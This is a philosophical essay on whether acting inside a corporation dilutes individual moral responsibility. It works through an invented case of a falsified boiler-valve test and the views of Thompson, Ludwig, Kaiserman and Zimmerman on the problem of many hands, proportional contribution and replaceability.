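# Whether individual moral responsibility is diluted when people act inside corporations

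## What it would mean for a company to reduce an employee's responsibility

Moral philosophers, political theorists and business ethicists study how responsible each person is when many people contribute to harm done by companies, governments and other large organisations. Many people think an employee who contributes to a harm under instruction, in a defined job and alongside others, is less responsible than someone who does the same thing alone. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true, partly because "responsible" can mean several things.

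An invented case helps distinguish the meanings. A company makes boiler safety valves, which release steam when the pressure gets too high. A technician tests a faulty batch, gets a failing result and records a pass because an engineer told her to. The engineer was trying to meet a deadline set by a manager. A clerk who knows none of this ships the batch. A director had earlier ignored warnings about the valves. A customer installs one of the valves, the boiler bursts, and one person dies.

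Suppose a self-employed tester, working alone, fakes the same result for his own convenience, and a boiler bursts in the same way. Few people would hesitate to hold him responsible for the death. If the technician is less responsible than the self-employed tester, something about the company must explain the difference.

### Causing a death, having a duty and being responsible

English speakers use "responsible" in at least three ways. "A flaw in the casting was responsible for the burst" means that the flaw caused it. "The technician was responsible for testing the batch" means that testing was her duty, which was true before anything went wrong and doesn't imply that she is to blame. Someone may also be responsible for a death in the sense that it is appropriate to blame them or to demand an apology or an explanation. When the event is a good one, the appropriate response is praise. A casting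 flaw can't be responsible in this third sense. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* makes a similar distinction between task, causal and moral responsibility.

Outcome responsibility here means the relation between a person and an event that makes it appropriate to blame or praise the person for the event, or to demand an explanation. A person can help to cause an event, or have a duty about it, without being responsible for it in this sense. The clerk helped to cause the death, since the valve would not have reached the customer if she had left it in the warehouse, but she seems a poor target for blame. A second technician, who properly tested other batches, had the same duties as the first but has no connection with the death.

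*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, examines responsibility in large groups. It distinguishes five meanings of the word, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Responsibility as virtue and as obligation concern what a person should take on or bring about, while accountability, blameworthiness and liability concern something that has already happened.

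A person's blameworthiness, or how much blame they deserve, depends on the duties they breached as well as on their responsibility for the outcome. Suppose an operator at the boiler plant had seen the pressure climbing and vented the steam into a corridor. He knew this would scald a colleague, but he did it because the boiler would otherwise have exploded and killed a dozen people. He is responsible for the scalds because he chose to cause them, and he owes the colleague an explanation. But he deserves no blame, and probably some praise.

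Liability is what a person may have to pay or suffer because of a wrong, and it can fall on people who had no part in the wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* gives the example of the US Navy, where it is not uncommon for every enlisted sailor on a ship to lose shore leave because several of them misbehaved. The sailors who behaved well lose their leave without becoming responsible for the misbehavior. Conversely, if the valve maker compensates the dead person's family in full, the technician may owe them no money, but this doesn't settle how responsible she is.

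### Justification and excuse

An employee who wants to escape blame can offer a justification or an excuse. A justification shows that the act was not wrong, as with the operator who vented the steam. An excuse reduces or removes the blame for an act that was still wrong.

*Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, by Silver and Garofalo, illustrates excuses with a poisoning. Jill puts poison in Mary's tea, but she took it from a bag labeled "sugar", and the false label was not her fault. Normally a wrongful act is evidence of ill will or too little regard for the victim. Jill's ignorance blocks that inference, and blaming her would be unfair. Silver and Garofalo describe such a person as "blameworthy but not to be blamed". It is simpler to say that the excuse reduces the blame she deserves. The clerk at the valve maker seems to be in much the same position as Jill.

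Whether the technician was wrong to alter the result depends on which defence she has. If a person in her job really ought to record whatever the engineer tells her to, altering the result was not wrong, and the next technician may do the same. If her only defence is that she feared losing her job, it was wrong, the next technician should refuse, and the only open question is how harshly to judge her.

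### How responsibility comes in degrees

A company can reduce an employee's responsibility only if responsibility comes in degrees. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman holds that it does, and that it varies with how much the person's act contributed to the outcome, how freely she acted, and what she could foresee.

Contribution is a matter of cause and effect. Kaiserman thinks several acts can contribute unequally to one result, much as co-authors can write unequal amounts of a book. Other philosophers deny this and say that an act either is a cause of something or is not.

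Kaiserman thinks people act freely to the extent that they respond to the reasons for and against what they are doing. A kleptomaniac who takes a watch compulsively causes the owner's loss but is not responsible for it. If the technician weighed the engineer's instruction and followed it, she acted fairly freely. If he threatened her and she panicked and wrote the number down without thinking, she acted much less freely.

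For foresight, it is arguably enough that she knew, or should have known, that a false test result carried a large enough risk of this sort of harm. She need not have pictured this particular boiler or victim. People disagree about how strong the link between a person's state of mind and the outcome has to be.

The five people at the valve maker differ in what they contributed, how freely they acted and what they could foresee. The clerk made a real contribution and acted freely, but she could foresee nothing. The director was also free and had more reason than anyone to expect trouble, but he contributed by failing to act, and it is hard to say how much that added. The manager only set a date. Whether he could have foreseen that somebody would fake a test to meet it depends on facts such as how tight the deadline was and what had happened the last time.

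Managers can split a job into pieces so small that each one contributes little, put employees under pressure, or keep information in one department from reaching another. Each of these can reduce an employee's responsibility by changing what she does, how freely she does it or what she knows. This is different from being less responsible because other people are responsible too.

### The problem of many hands

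Many officials contribute in many different ways to the decisions and policies of a modern state, so it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the standard statement of this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and named it the problem of many hands. The name plays on the older problem of "dirty hands", which asks whether public office may require acts that would be wrong in private life. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), Thompson complains that writers on dirty hands tend to picture a solitary leader who gathers the facts, agonises and then carries out the decision alone, though governments and companies seldom work that way.

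Thompson (1980) argues that the two usual ways of assigning responsibility, by hierarchy and collectively, distort the notion of responsibility. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) returns to the problem, considering companies as well as governments, and explains why blaming only individuals and blaming only the organisation both look unfair.

Trying to find individuals to blame can end with penalties for people who could not have prevented the harm, or with someone taking responsibility and suffering nothing for it. At the valve maker, the clerk might lose her job while the director reads out a statement. Blaming only the company treats all its members alike, so either everyone is equally to blame, which is hard on the clerk, or no one is, which lets the director escape blame. The consequences still reach individuals, since a company cannot pay a fine or reform itself without its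 members bearing some of the cost and doing the work. Thompson also worries that penalties are less likely to improve anyone's behavior if they miss the people who could reasonably think of themselves as responsible.

Thompson does not object to fining or condemning organisations, but he thinks individuals should be held responsible too. On his account, a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her act or omission was a cause of it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. This is close to Kaiserman's account, except that Thompson treats causation as a threshold. Once her act or omission counts as a cause, her degree of responsibility depends on what she knew and what else she could have done. He also holds that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionately larger part of the compensation.

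*Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988), a review of Thompson's book on political ethics, describes how responsibility varies among people in large institutions. People who fought a policy are less responsible for it than people who pushed it, and those with more resources, knowledge or better access are more responsible than those with less. People also remain responsible for what they did in earlier posts. Thompson's example is Abe Beame, who inherited a fiscal crisis as mayor of New York. Thompson does not blame Beame for the steps he had to take to bring the crisis under control. But Beame had earlier been the city's controller and its budget director, and he carries a great share of the blame for the accounting practices that led to the crisis.

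How easily we can find someone responsible also depends largely on how we describe the outcome. Thompson's example is the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Under a strict test, it may be that nobody caused the environmental damage, but it is easier to identify who failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, it may be hard to determine who is responsible for the death at the boiler plant but quite easy to determine who is responsible for the false entry in the test log.

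Even so, Thompson thinks something is left over after everyone has received the blame they are due, because the harm can still look far bigger than all the individual faults combined. This view comes close to treating responsibility as a fixed quantity that should match the size of the harm, an assumption its critics call the pie fallacy.

Van de Poel and his co-authors define the problem of many hands more strongly than Thompson did. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that it arises when it is reasonable to hold the collective responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any of the individuals responsible. In Thompson's version, the responsible people are hard to find, but there may be many of them. The valve maker has Thompson's problem, but it is much less clear that it has van de Poel's, because it may be reasonable to hold the technician or the engineer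 responsible. Braham and van Hees argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that philosophers, including Thompson, have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in such cases.

### Five claims an employee might be making

An employee who says that the company diluted her responsibility could mean any of the following.

- Others share it. The technician points to the engineer, the manager and the director, and says that with so many people responsible, less of it falls on her. Strictly speaking, only this is dilution: the claim that a person is less responsible for an outcome because other people are responsible for it too.
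- I was replaceable. If she had refused, a colleague would have changed the number and the same boiler would have burst. Here the point is how little difference she made. She could say it even if nobody else had done anything wrong yet.
- I was ordered, or I did not know. The technician can say that she was ordered and the clerk can say that she did not know. Both are offering excuses, and both are talking about their own freedom or knowledge.
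- My job permitted it. The manager says that setting deadlines is what managers are for. He is offering a justification, so if he is right he has nothing to be excused for.
- The company did it. On this view the wrong belongs to the valve maker itself, as a group agent with aims and decisions of its own, and the people inside it are the wrong ones to blame.

Any of these can be true when the others are false. A colleague may have been ready to take the employee's place even though nobody gave an order. An employee may also have been afraid to refuse an order that no colleague would have obeyed. People defending themselves tend to present several of these as if they were one, which makes the defence sound stronger than any of its parts.

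Responsibility can be hard to prove without being reduced. If the entry in the test log has no name beside it, an investigator may never find out who made it, but the technician is as responsible as if she had signed it. She may also feel no guilt because the instruction came from the engineer. Psychologists call this sort of effect diffusion of responsibility, and it leaves open whether she is right to feel that way. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, notes that when many people are involved in a harm, those who bear some responsibility are less likely to see that they do, and others are less likely to hold them responsible. He could not describe either as a failure unless those people were still responsible. Onlookers also make mistakes when they assign blame to several people. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* observes that people tend to excuse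 one culprit, at least partly, once they have identified another.

There are three broad answers to whether acting with others changes a person's responsibility. The first is that it can reduce it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would hold members of a loose group responsible in proportion to what each contributed, so the leaders of a looting mob bear more responsibility than those who hung back. On this view, someone who plays a small part in a group bears less responsibility than someone who did the whole thing alone.

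Another answer is that responsibility stays the same. Michael Zimmerman holds everyone who takes part in a group's wrongdoing fully responsible, with exceptions such as a teenager whom the others coerced. His examples involve loose groups, not companies.

The remaining answer is that a company can increase an employee's responsibility. Larry May argues that members of a community share in what their fellow members do and bear responsibility for some of the harms their community commits, even if they took no part in them. If this applies to the valve maker, a bookkeeper who never touched the batch might still bear some responsibility.

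## Does each person's share shrink as more people contribute?

When the technician at the valve maker points out that an engineer, a manager and a director also contributed to the death, she relies on an argument that people rarely state in full. It goes roughly like this.

1. A person's responsibility for an outcome is proportional to how much her act contributed to causing it.
2. When several people bring about one outcome, each of them makes only part of the total contribution.
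3. The more people contribute, the smaller each part tends to be.
4. So someone who contributes alongside others is less responsible than someone who does the same thing alone, and she becomes less responsible as more people join in.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, calls the claim about proportion the Dilution Principle. He thinks it is natural but false. The principle concerns only what a person contributed, not whether anyone else is responsible. But people often reach the same conclusion more directly, by assuming that each outcome carries a fixed amount of responsibility.

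### The fixed total

In *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), Michael Zimmerman denies that anyone's responsibility shrinks as more people contribute. He thinks talk of "sharing" misleads us because it suggests a pie of fixed size, with smaller slices for a larger group. If responsibility worked that way, a wrongdoer could reduce his own by bringing friends along. "What an easy 'out' that would be!", Zimmerman writes, and *Graded causation and moral responsibility* (Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, 2024) quotes the line with approval.

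Kaiserman, who named this mistake the pie fallacy, argues more generally that how responsible someone is depends only on facts about her, the outcome and the relations between them. Other people can change those facts. If somebody slips her a drug that takes away her control, she is less responsible for what she then does. But her responsibility is reduced because she lost control, and it would be reduced just as much if she had swallowed the drug by accident.

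Suppose investigators learn that the engineer was having a psychotic episode when he gave his instruction. Nobody could have noticed, and he was not responsible for anything he did that day. If the total amount of responsibility were fixed, the technician's share would have to grow to make up for his. But the discovery doesn't change what she did, why she did it, or what she knew, so it is hard to see how it could make her more responsible.

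People still commonly assume that each person's share of responsibility shrinks as more people contribute. Some cognitive behavioral therapists ask patients who feel guilty about an event to divide a pie chart among everyone responsible for it. The exercise may well help the patients, but that doesn't make the chart accurate. In *Individuals, Groups, and Shared Moral Responsibility*, Mellema (1988) tried to separate the factors that affect how responsible each member of a group is from those that people wrongly think do. He blamed confusion about these factors for much of the public's uncertainty about taking part in groups.

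Someone can give up the claim that the total is fixed and still defend the numbered argument by saying that each person in a group contributes less than a person acting alone. Ludwig's cases target this more careful version of the argument.

### A tenth of a death

In the case Ludwig calls Equal Blows, ten men set out together to beat another man to death, and they succeed. Each lands the same number of equally hard blows, and the victim would have survived if any one of them had stayed at home. According to the Dilution Principle, each man is responsible for a tenth of a death, though it is unclear whether that means anything.

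Ludwig finds this unacceptable because each man intended a whole death and got what he intended, yet no one would be responsible for a whole death. The gang could also reduce each member's blame by recruiting more people. Indiana University's *Who Is Responsible*, a short statement of the same position, describes someone who wants to kill a rival who has fallen into a pit. He recruits a million people to drop in one grain of sand each. If responsibility is proportional to contribution, a million people have killed the rival on purpose and none of them is significantly to blame.

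These consequences are ugly, but they don't explain why each attacker should be fully responsible. Ludwig considers two quick explanations and rejects both. The first is that dividing responsibility would give gangs a license to kill. He objects that this would explain why it is useful to treat each attacker as fully responsible, but not why each one is. The second is that a death has no parts to hand out, so we have to assign the whole death to every attacker. He objects that it might be unjust to assign a whole death to someone who did a tenth of the killing.

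We also seem to reach the same verdict when the harm can be divided into parts. In Money Heist, ten thieves work together to steal $100 million from the Denver mint, each doing an equal share of the work. If responsibility were divided among them, each would be guilty of no more than a petty theft, given enough thieves. Ludwig thinks this can't be right, because it ignores that they carried out the theft together.

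Ludwig's own explanation is based on what each person intends. He argues that people intend to do something together when each of them intends to help bring it about through a plan that includes them all. (He thinks these individual intentions are enough, and that a group needs no mind of its own.) So each attacker intends to bring about the victim's death, as a lone killer would, except that his plan includes nine other men who also strike. Ludwig thinks this difference is morally irrelevant and concludes that each attacker is as much to blame as if he had been the only killer.

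Ludwig argues that nobody brings about a death entirely by his own efforts. This is his reply to the objection that a lone killer thinks he can kill his victim by himself, while each attacker knows he can't. A lone gunman relies on his gun working, on having enough light to aim and, if he is lying in wait, on his victim's habits. Each attacker relies on the other nine in the same way.

The same reasoning applies to Unequal Blows, in which some of the men hit harder or more often than others. The man who struck least is as responsible as the man who struck most, because he intended the same death and helped bring it about. Likewise, Ludwig holds that someone who hires an assassin is fully responsible for the killing, although he never touches the victim.

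Intention alone isn't enough to make someone responsible, however. Imagine an eleventh man who secretly decides to join in but gets stuck in traffic. He intends the death as much as the others do, but he isn't responsible for it, because he contributed nothing. Ludwig can agree, since he requires every responsible member to have contributed something. But he then has to explain why contributing little doesn't make a person less responsible, if contributing nothing means he isn't responsible at all. Like Thompson, Ludwig has to treat contribution as a threshold. He argues that he can find no relevant difference between killing alone and killing with others, but this won't persuade someone who thinks the size of the contribution *is* a relevant difference.

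### Harm that nobody intended

Ludwig's argument would rarely apply to companies if it covered only intended harm, because companies seldom set out to kill anyone. He extends it with a case called Filling the Tank. An aquarium hires ten men to fill a tank with buckets of salt water and promises them a bonus if they finish by noon. They notice that a toddler has fallen in. They don't want to harm him, but they keep filling the tank knowing that he will drown, and he does.

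Ludwig first imagines one man filling the tank. If the man does it in order to drown the child, he is fully responsible for the death. If he only wants the bonus and knows that the child will drown, he may be less vicious, but Ludwig thinks he is just as responsible. This is because we have a duty not to harm people, not merely a duty not to harm them on purpose. If foreseeing the death is as bad as intending it when one man fills the tank, the same should be true when ten men do.

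The doctrine of double effect, which some philosophers accept, sometimes permits people to cause harm they foresee but don't intend. Ludwig points out that it wouldn't permit what the ten men did, because it applies only when the aim is good enough to outweigh the harm, and filling a tank by noon is not good enough.

In Unintended Tank Filling, ten men act independently rather than as a team. An aquarium pays a dollar for every bucket of water poured into a tank, and each man turns up on his own. Each sees the child in the tank and the other men, and realizes that together they will fill it. Ludwig holds each of them fully responsible for the drowning. Departments in a large company can be in much the same position. They have no joint plan to produce the harm, and may hardly speak to one another, but each can see the combined result of their work.

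Ludwig does allow for cases in which people answer only for their own part. In Armored Car, a security van overturns and spills its money, and twenty bystanders take $1,000 each. Each can see that the total loss will be $20,000, but each is responsible for only $1,000, because the total is just the sum of twenty separate losses, each caused by one person. The drowning can't be divided this way because no bucket caused a separate part of it.

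The money in Money Heist is just as easy to divide, but the thieves were working together to take all of it. So for Ludwig, it matters both whether the harm is a sum of separate harms and whether people were acting together.

| | Acting together | Acting separately, but foreseeing the result |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm is a sum of separate harms** | Money Heist: each is responsible for the whole | Armored Car: each is responsible for a part |
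| **The harm is not a sum of separate harms** | Equal Blows, Filling the Tank: each is responsible for the whole | Unintended Tank Filling: each is responsible for the whole |

This is plausible for ordinary business fraud. If twenty salespeople each independently overcharge a customer by $1,000, each should answer for $1,000. If they agreed on the scheme at a sales meeting, it seems right that each should answer for all $20,000.

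The position is harder to accept on a larger scale. Ludwig asks whether everyone in an industrialized society who contributes to global warming is fully to blame for its consequences, and admits that this may seem incredible. He answers that people have many other obligations to balance against this one, and that they can do most by pressing their governments to act. That may be good advice, but it doesn't make it easier to believe that each of them is fully to blame.

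### One bullet or two

Kaiserman tests the same question with three hypothetical shootings. In One Assassin, A shoots V and the bullet kills him. In Two Assassins, A and B independently shoot V at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough to kill him. In Two Assassins (Hardy Victim), the situation looks the same to both gunmen, but V is unusually tough and it takes both bullets to kill him.

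Zimmerman thinks A is equally responsible in all three cases. Kaiserman agrees about Two Assassins, where A's shot was enough to cause V's death, just as it was when A acted alone. The objection that V would have died anyway is a separate argument. Since B is also fully responsible, and A is no less responsible because of him, this case is enough to refute the idea that people divide a fixed total of responsibility.

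Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs reach the same verdict about companies that poison a river. If ten units of a chemical will kill off a species of fish, a company that dumps ten units is equally responsible whether one or two other companies also dump ten. They suggest that it may not feel that way because, if a thousand companies were dumping chemicals, the practice would look normal and it would be harder for any one company to behave better than the rest. Perhaps that difficulty partly excuses each company, but then the number of culprits matters only because doing the right thing tends to be harder when there are more of them.

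Kaiserman disagrees with Zimmerman about Hardy Victim. A's bullet only helped to cause the death, so Kaiserman thinks A is less responsible for it than a lone assassin would be. On his view, this is because A contributed less to the death, not because B takes half the pie. If the other bullet had come from a gun that went off by accident on a shelf, A's contribution would be the same, so his responsibility would be reduced by the same amount, and nobody would be responsible for the rest. If the number of wrongdoers were what mattered, A would be fully responsible in that case, because he would be the only one.

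In a corrected example from *Partial Liability* (2017), another of Kaiserman's papers, a drunk driver and a rainstorm jointly cause a crash. Given the background circumstances, the probability of a crash is 0.9 with the driver's drunkenness and 0.2 with the rainstorm. Dividing each probability by their sum, 1.1, gives the driver a contribution of about 0.82 and the storm about 0.18. The two contributions add up to one, so there is a fixed total, but it is a total of causal contribution, and nobody is responsible for the storm's 0.18.

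So Kaiserman accepts something close to the Dilution Principle but rejects the idea that responsibility is a fixed pie for people to divide. In Hardy Victim, A is less responsible because his own act fell short of causing the death, not because B is also responsible, so there is no dilution in the strict sense.

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs side with Kaiserman here too. They compare a company that dumps all ten units with one that dumps five while another company dumps the other five. They think the company that dumps five is less responsible for the loss of the fish. Most people would probably agree, but that company also did less, and we may be responding to that. A fairer test would keep its conduct the same. Suppose it dumps five units into a river where five are enough, or into one where ten are needed and somebody else supplies the rest. It is much less obvious that the company is less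 responsible in the second case.

### Another person's act as a cause or as background

Zimmerman argues that in every version of the shooting, whether A kills V depends on other conditions. Nothing can be in the bullet's way, V can't be wearing a bulletproof vest, and the laws of physics must hold. When V is hardy, A also needs B's bullet. Zimmerman sees no reason why this condition should make A less responsible just because it involves another person. Ludwig makes a similar argument about the nine other attackers.

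Kaiserman replies that when we ask who is responsible for something, we hold some of its conditions fixed as background and look for causes among the rest. He thinks we tend to hold fixed whatever is normal, which can mean that it usually happens, works as designed or is allowed. So we tend to treat the empty space between two people in a street as background, but not a second assassin opening fire.

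Kaiserman's best evidence is a case in which A plants a bomb outside V's house and lights the fuse, which fizzles out. B, another enemy of V's, happens to walk past and relights it, and the bomb kills V. A seems substantially less responsible than he would have been if the fuse had burned to the end the first time, and this seems true even if lightning relit it. Kaiserman can say that what A did was not enough, in normal circumstances, to kill anyone. Anyone who treats B's act as a background condition needs another explanation. Zimmerman tentatively suggests that people often can't foresee what others will do, but A correctly foresaw that his bomb would kill V.

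Both views have awkward implications. Ludwig and Zimmerman hold that the size of a contribution never affects how responsible someone is, as long as they contribute something. On their view, if one company dumps nine units of poison and another adds the fatal tenth, both knowing exactly what they are doing, they are equally responsible for the dead fish. Someone who drops one grain of sand into the pit, knowing what the other 999,999 people are doing, is as responsible for the death as a man who fills in the pit by himself.

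Kaiserman has to accept that responsibility depends partly on what counts as normal, so two people can agree about every physical fact and still disagree about who caused what. He also brings back a limited version of the "easy out". His assassins act separately, but if the same reasoning applies to a gang, each of ten equal and necessary blows presumably makes a tenth of the contribution.

Kaiserman could narrow the gap in two ways. First, a gang member may contribute more than his own blows, since he also encourages the others to strike. Second, a person who is less responsible for the outcome may still deserve just as much blame. In Hardy Victim, A presumably thought his bullet would be enough, and he had no control over how tough V was. Kaiserman grants that A may therefore be as blameworthy as a lone assassin.

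### Whether contribution comes in degrees

All of this assumes that one act can contribute more to an outcome than another. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither causation nor causal contribution comes in degrees. Its main example is a paper with several authors, following Kaiserman's comparison of joint causes to co-authors. Suppose one author had the idea, without which there might have been no paper, but did almost no work on it. Another put in most of the hours, chasing references and tidying up. A third wrote most of the words. Baron, Beebee and colleagues think the question of who contributed most has no answer until someone specifies most of what, such as hours or words.

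One might hope to combine these into an overall ranking. Baron and colleagues argue that this is impossible, using a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about combining individual preferences into a collective one. The method of combining would have to meet four conditions:

- It works for any set of rankings.
- It puts one cause above another whenever all the rankings do.
- It compares two causes without regard to how either compares with a third.
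- It does not simply copy one of the rankings every time.

Arrow showed that no method of producing a complete ranking can meet all four conditions. Baron and colleagues think degrees of causation would have to meet them, and conclude that causation does not come in degrees.

They don't conclude that everyone is equally responsible. Suppose a company goes bankrupt after one director's negligence costs it $1 million and another's costs it $100,000. We can hold the first director more responsible because he caused more of the losses, without saying he was "more of a cause" of the bankruptcy. But if his negligence was mild and the second director's was outrageous, we may judge the second more responsible, because negligence also comes in degrees. When two people cause a death, we can ask who struck harder or who did more of the planning.

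This helps Zimmerman less than one might expect. Kaiserman can drop degrees of contribution and still say that A is less responsible in Hardy Victim because his shot wasn't sufficient to kill. Baron and colleagues allow that how close an act came to being sufficient or necessary can affect how responsible someone is. This is a bigger problem for the Dilution Principle, because without a single scale of contribution, responsibility has nothing to be proportional to.

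The valve maker case raises the same problem as the paper. If the technician would never have altered a result unprompted, the engineer's instruction was closer to being necessary for the death than most of what the others did. The technician's false entry came closer to being sufficient, since little else had to go wrong after it. The director ignored warnings that might have prevented all of this. Asking which of them contributed most is unlikely to help an investigator.

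### Whether a smaller contribution means less blame

Talbert (2024) argues in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes* that how much blame people deserve never depends on what their acts cause. On his account, blaming someone involves resenting them, and resentment is appropriate when they have failed to show others proper regard. A person's motives and intentions can amount to such a failure, but a bad outcome can't, nor can the fact that the person caused it.

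Talbert discusses a man who sees a child drowning, thinks he could easily save the child and decides not to. Unknown to the man, sharks in the water would have stopped him. The sharks may mean that he isn't responsible for failing to save the child, but on Talbert's view he deserves as much blame as if the water had been safe. Similarly, each of ten attackers deserves as much blame as a lone killer with the same motives, and nobody has to measure their contributions to work this out.

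If Talbert is right, dilution could not make anyone less blameworthy, even if it made them less responsible for the outcome. But his view also implies that the technician deserves no more blame when the boiler bursts than she would if the valve had never been installed. Many people would condemn a fatal deception more strongly than one that happened to do no harm. If they are right, it matters for blame whether Ludwig or Kaiserman is right about responsibility for outcomes.

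### Why courts divide damages

Courts often divide damages among several wrongdoers, which may seem to show that responsibility can be divided. Suppose a court awards the dead person's family $1 million from three companies and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the valve maker, 30 percent to the company that installed the boiler and 10 percent to the company that inspected it.

Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full $1 million from any of the three companies. If the inspection company pays, it can normally recover $600,000 from the valve maker and $300,000 from the installer. If the installer is bankrupt, the other two companies cover its share, and the family still gets $1 million. Under proportionate liability, the inspection company owes at most $100,000, and if the installer is bankrupt, the family gets $300,000 less.

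Under joint and several liability, each company owes the family the full amount whatever its percentage, just as it would if it had been the only wrongdoer. The family lost only $1 million, so it can't collect $3 million, and whatever one company pays, the others no longer have to. Because blame has no fixed total, the family can resent the installer bitterly without resenting the valve maker any less.

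Legislatures can also change how damages are divided. Victoria and South Australia passed laws in 1993 introducing proportionate liability for building cases, and other Australian states and territories followed. A negligent builder presumably did not become less morally responsible for a collapsed wall on the day his state's law took effect.

*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* notes that courts also don't always follow clear and consistent principles when they divide damages. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, reports that many defendants in cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, prefer to split the damages equally instead of according to what each of them caused. Equal shares guarantee them larger deductions when a case goes to a verdict. That makes the preference sensible for defendants, but it doesn't show who is responsible for the cancer.

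In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) argues that defendants should pay for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing it. He bases this on the view that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, is a system of corrective justice, in which wrongdoers put right what they have done. If the rainstorm crash did $100,000 of damage, the drunk driver would owe about $82,000 and the victim would bear the rest, because no one is liable for the storm's contribution.

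Someone who cares more about protecting victims will prefer to make the driver pay for everything. That preference is about who should bear the loss, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on how responsible the driver is.

### The technician, the engineer and the director

The technician and the engineer acted together to get a faulty batch through its test. If they knew, or should have known, that someone could be killed as a result, Ludwig would treat the case like Filling the Tank, and each would be as responsible for the death as if he or she had acted alone. The clerk, who could not have foreseen any of this, would not be responsible.

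On Kaiserman's view, the technician contributed only part of what caused the death, but working for a company did not reduce her share. Her false entry could not have killed anyone if the valve had been sound, and because a faulty valve isn't normal, the fault counts as a cause too. The same is true of the self-employed tester who faked the same result. The later steps, in which someone ships an approved valve and a customer installs it, are normal in both cases, so she contributed no less than he did.

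The engineer's instruction explains why she made the entry and may affect how freely she made it, but it doesn't make the entry a smaller part of what caused the death. The engineer's own contribution is harder to judge. If people at the plant reliably do what engineers tell them, his instruction was practically enough to get the batch approved. If most technicians would have refused, her willingness to go along looks more like a separate cause, and his contribution was smaller.

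A company could produce a real case of joint causation by requiring two signatures. Suppose that two technicians, each unaware of what the other is doing, both record a false pass, and that the batch could not have shipped with only one. This case has the same structure as Hardy Victim. Ludwig's reasoning implies that each technician is fully responsible if each should have foreseen the harm, while Kaiserman's implies that each is less responsible than the self-employed tester. If one technician is known to sign anything, Kaiserman's view gives no clear answer, because that technician's signature is normal in the sense of being expected but not in the sense of being permitted.

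Even if Kaiserman is right about their responsibility for the death, it doesn't follow that they deserve less blame. Each did everything in his power to get a dangerous batch approved. The company asked for two signatures to make this sort of fraud harder, and it would be odd if the rule gave the people who committed it an excuse.

Ludwig's view may make a minor employee as responsible as a director. If an assistant in the print room knows the test result is false and prints the safety certificate anyway, he contributes to the death and can foresee it, so he seems fully responsible for it, along with the director who ignored the warnings. But Ludwig says he has no space to consider hierarchy, roles, authority or delegation, and his cases all involve people of roughly equal standing.

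He does briefly add that people who hold a role in an organization are responsible for the decisions they control, and sometimes they alone are. In other cases, people who carry out a decision they recognize as harmful, fail to supervise or assign roles irresponsibly are also responsible. The print-room assistant would still be responsible because he knew what he was printing, but an assistant who had no reason to doubt the certificate would not be.

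Ludwig also compares each person's responsibility with what it would be if he had acted alone, and the result can differ from person to person. If the assistant was careless and barely looked at the certificate, he would have been less culpable acting alone than a deliberate forger, so he is less culpable inside the company too.

The assistant and the director also had different duties. The director was supposed to act on warnings and had the power to stop sales. The assistant had a duty not to help deceive customers, but it was not his job to supervise the factory. So even if both are fully responsible for the death, the director may deserve considerably more blame because he breached more duties than the assistant did.

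## Does it matter that someone else would have done it?

The technician's claim that she was replaceable doesn't depend on how much she contributed. Even if she alone caused the death, it would have happened without her.

People use this defence in two situations that are easy to confuse. In the first, a replacement is waiting. The technician fakes the result alone, but her colleague would have faked it if she had refused. In the second, more people are already taking part than are needed. Suppose the company releases a batch once two technicians have signed for it, and three knowingly sign for a faulty one. If any one of them had not signed, the batch would still have shipped without anyone stepping in. Kaiserman's two assassins are another example, because either bullet was enough to kill.

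Ludwig thinks people are no less responsible for what they did because someone else was ready to do it. If nobody else contributed, the person who acted is fully responsible, even though the harm would have happened anyway. He finds it harder to deal with cases where more people contributed than were needed to cause the harm.

### The excuse from alternative cause

Thompson calls "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" the excuse from alternative cause. He thinks it is more common in official life than in private life because it is more often true there. Organisations have many people who can do one another's jobs. But a self-employed tester could use the same excuse if his customer would otherwise have gone to another crooked tester.

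Thompson objects that if we accept the excuse for one person, we may have to accept it for everyone. The technician says her colleague would have faked the result if she hadn't. If the colleague had faked it, he could have said the same about somebody else, and so on, until no one is responsible.

This doesn't quite follow. If only two people at the plant, the technician and a colleague, are willing to fake results, the colleague gets his chance only after the technician has refused. Nobody else would do it if he refused too, so he couldn't use her excuse. But that hardly helps, because the technician deliberately faked a safety test, and the only person who couldn't have used her excuse is the colleague, who did nothing.

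When three people sign off on a batch that needs only two signatures, each can say that the other two signatures would have been enough. If one of the three had been honest, the batch would have needed both of the remaining signatures and neither signer would have had that excuse, so the third dishonest signature gives all three the excuse.

This shows only that the excuse has an unwelcome implication, not that it is wrong. Someone who thinks we are responsible only for what we make a difference to could reply that sometimes nobody is responsible. Thompson has a stronger argument against a technician who says that her colleague would have been *responsible* in her place. That technician assumes that whoever fakes the result is responsible for what follows, and she faked it. But a more careful technician could avoid this argument by saying only that the death would still have happened.

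Her excuse then rests on the premise that nobody is responsible for an outcome that would have happened without them. Apart from where this premise leads, there is good reason to reject it, because we can know who caused a death without knowing what would have happened otherwise. If a man pushes his rival off a cliff, he has killed him, even if another enemy was waiting further along the path to kill him.

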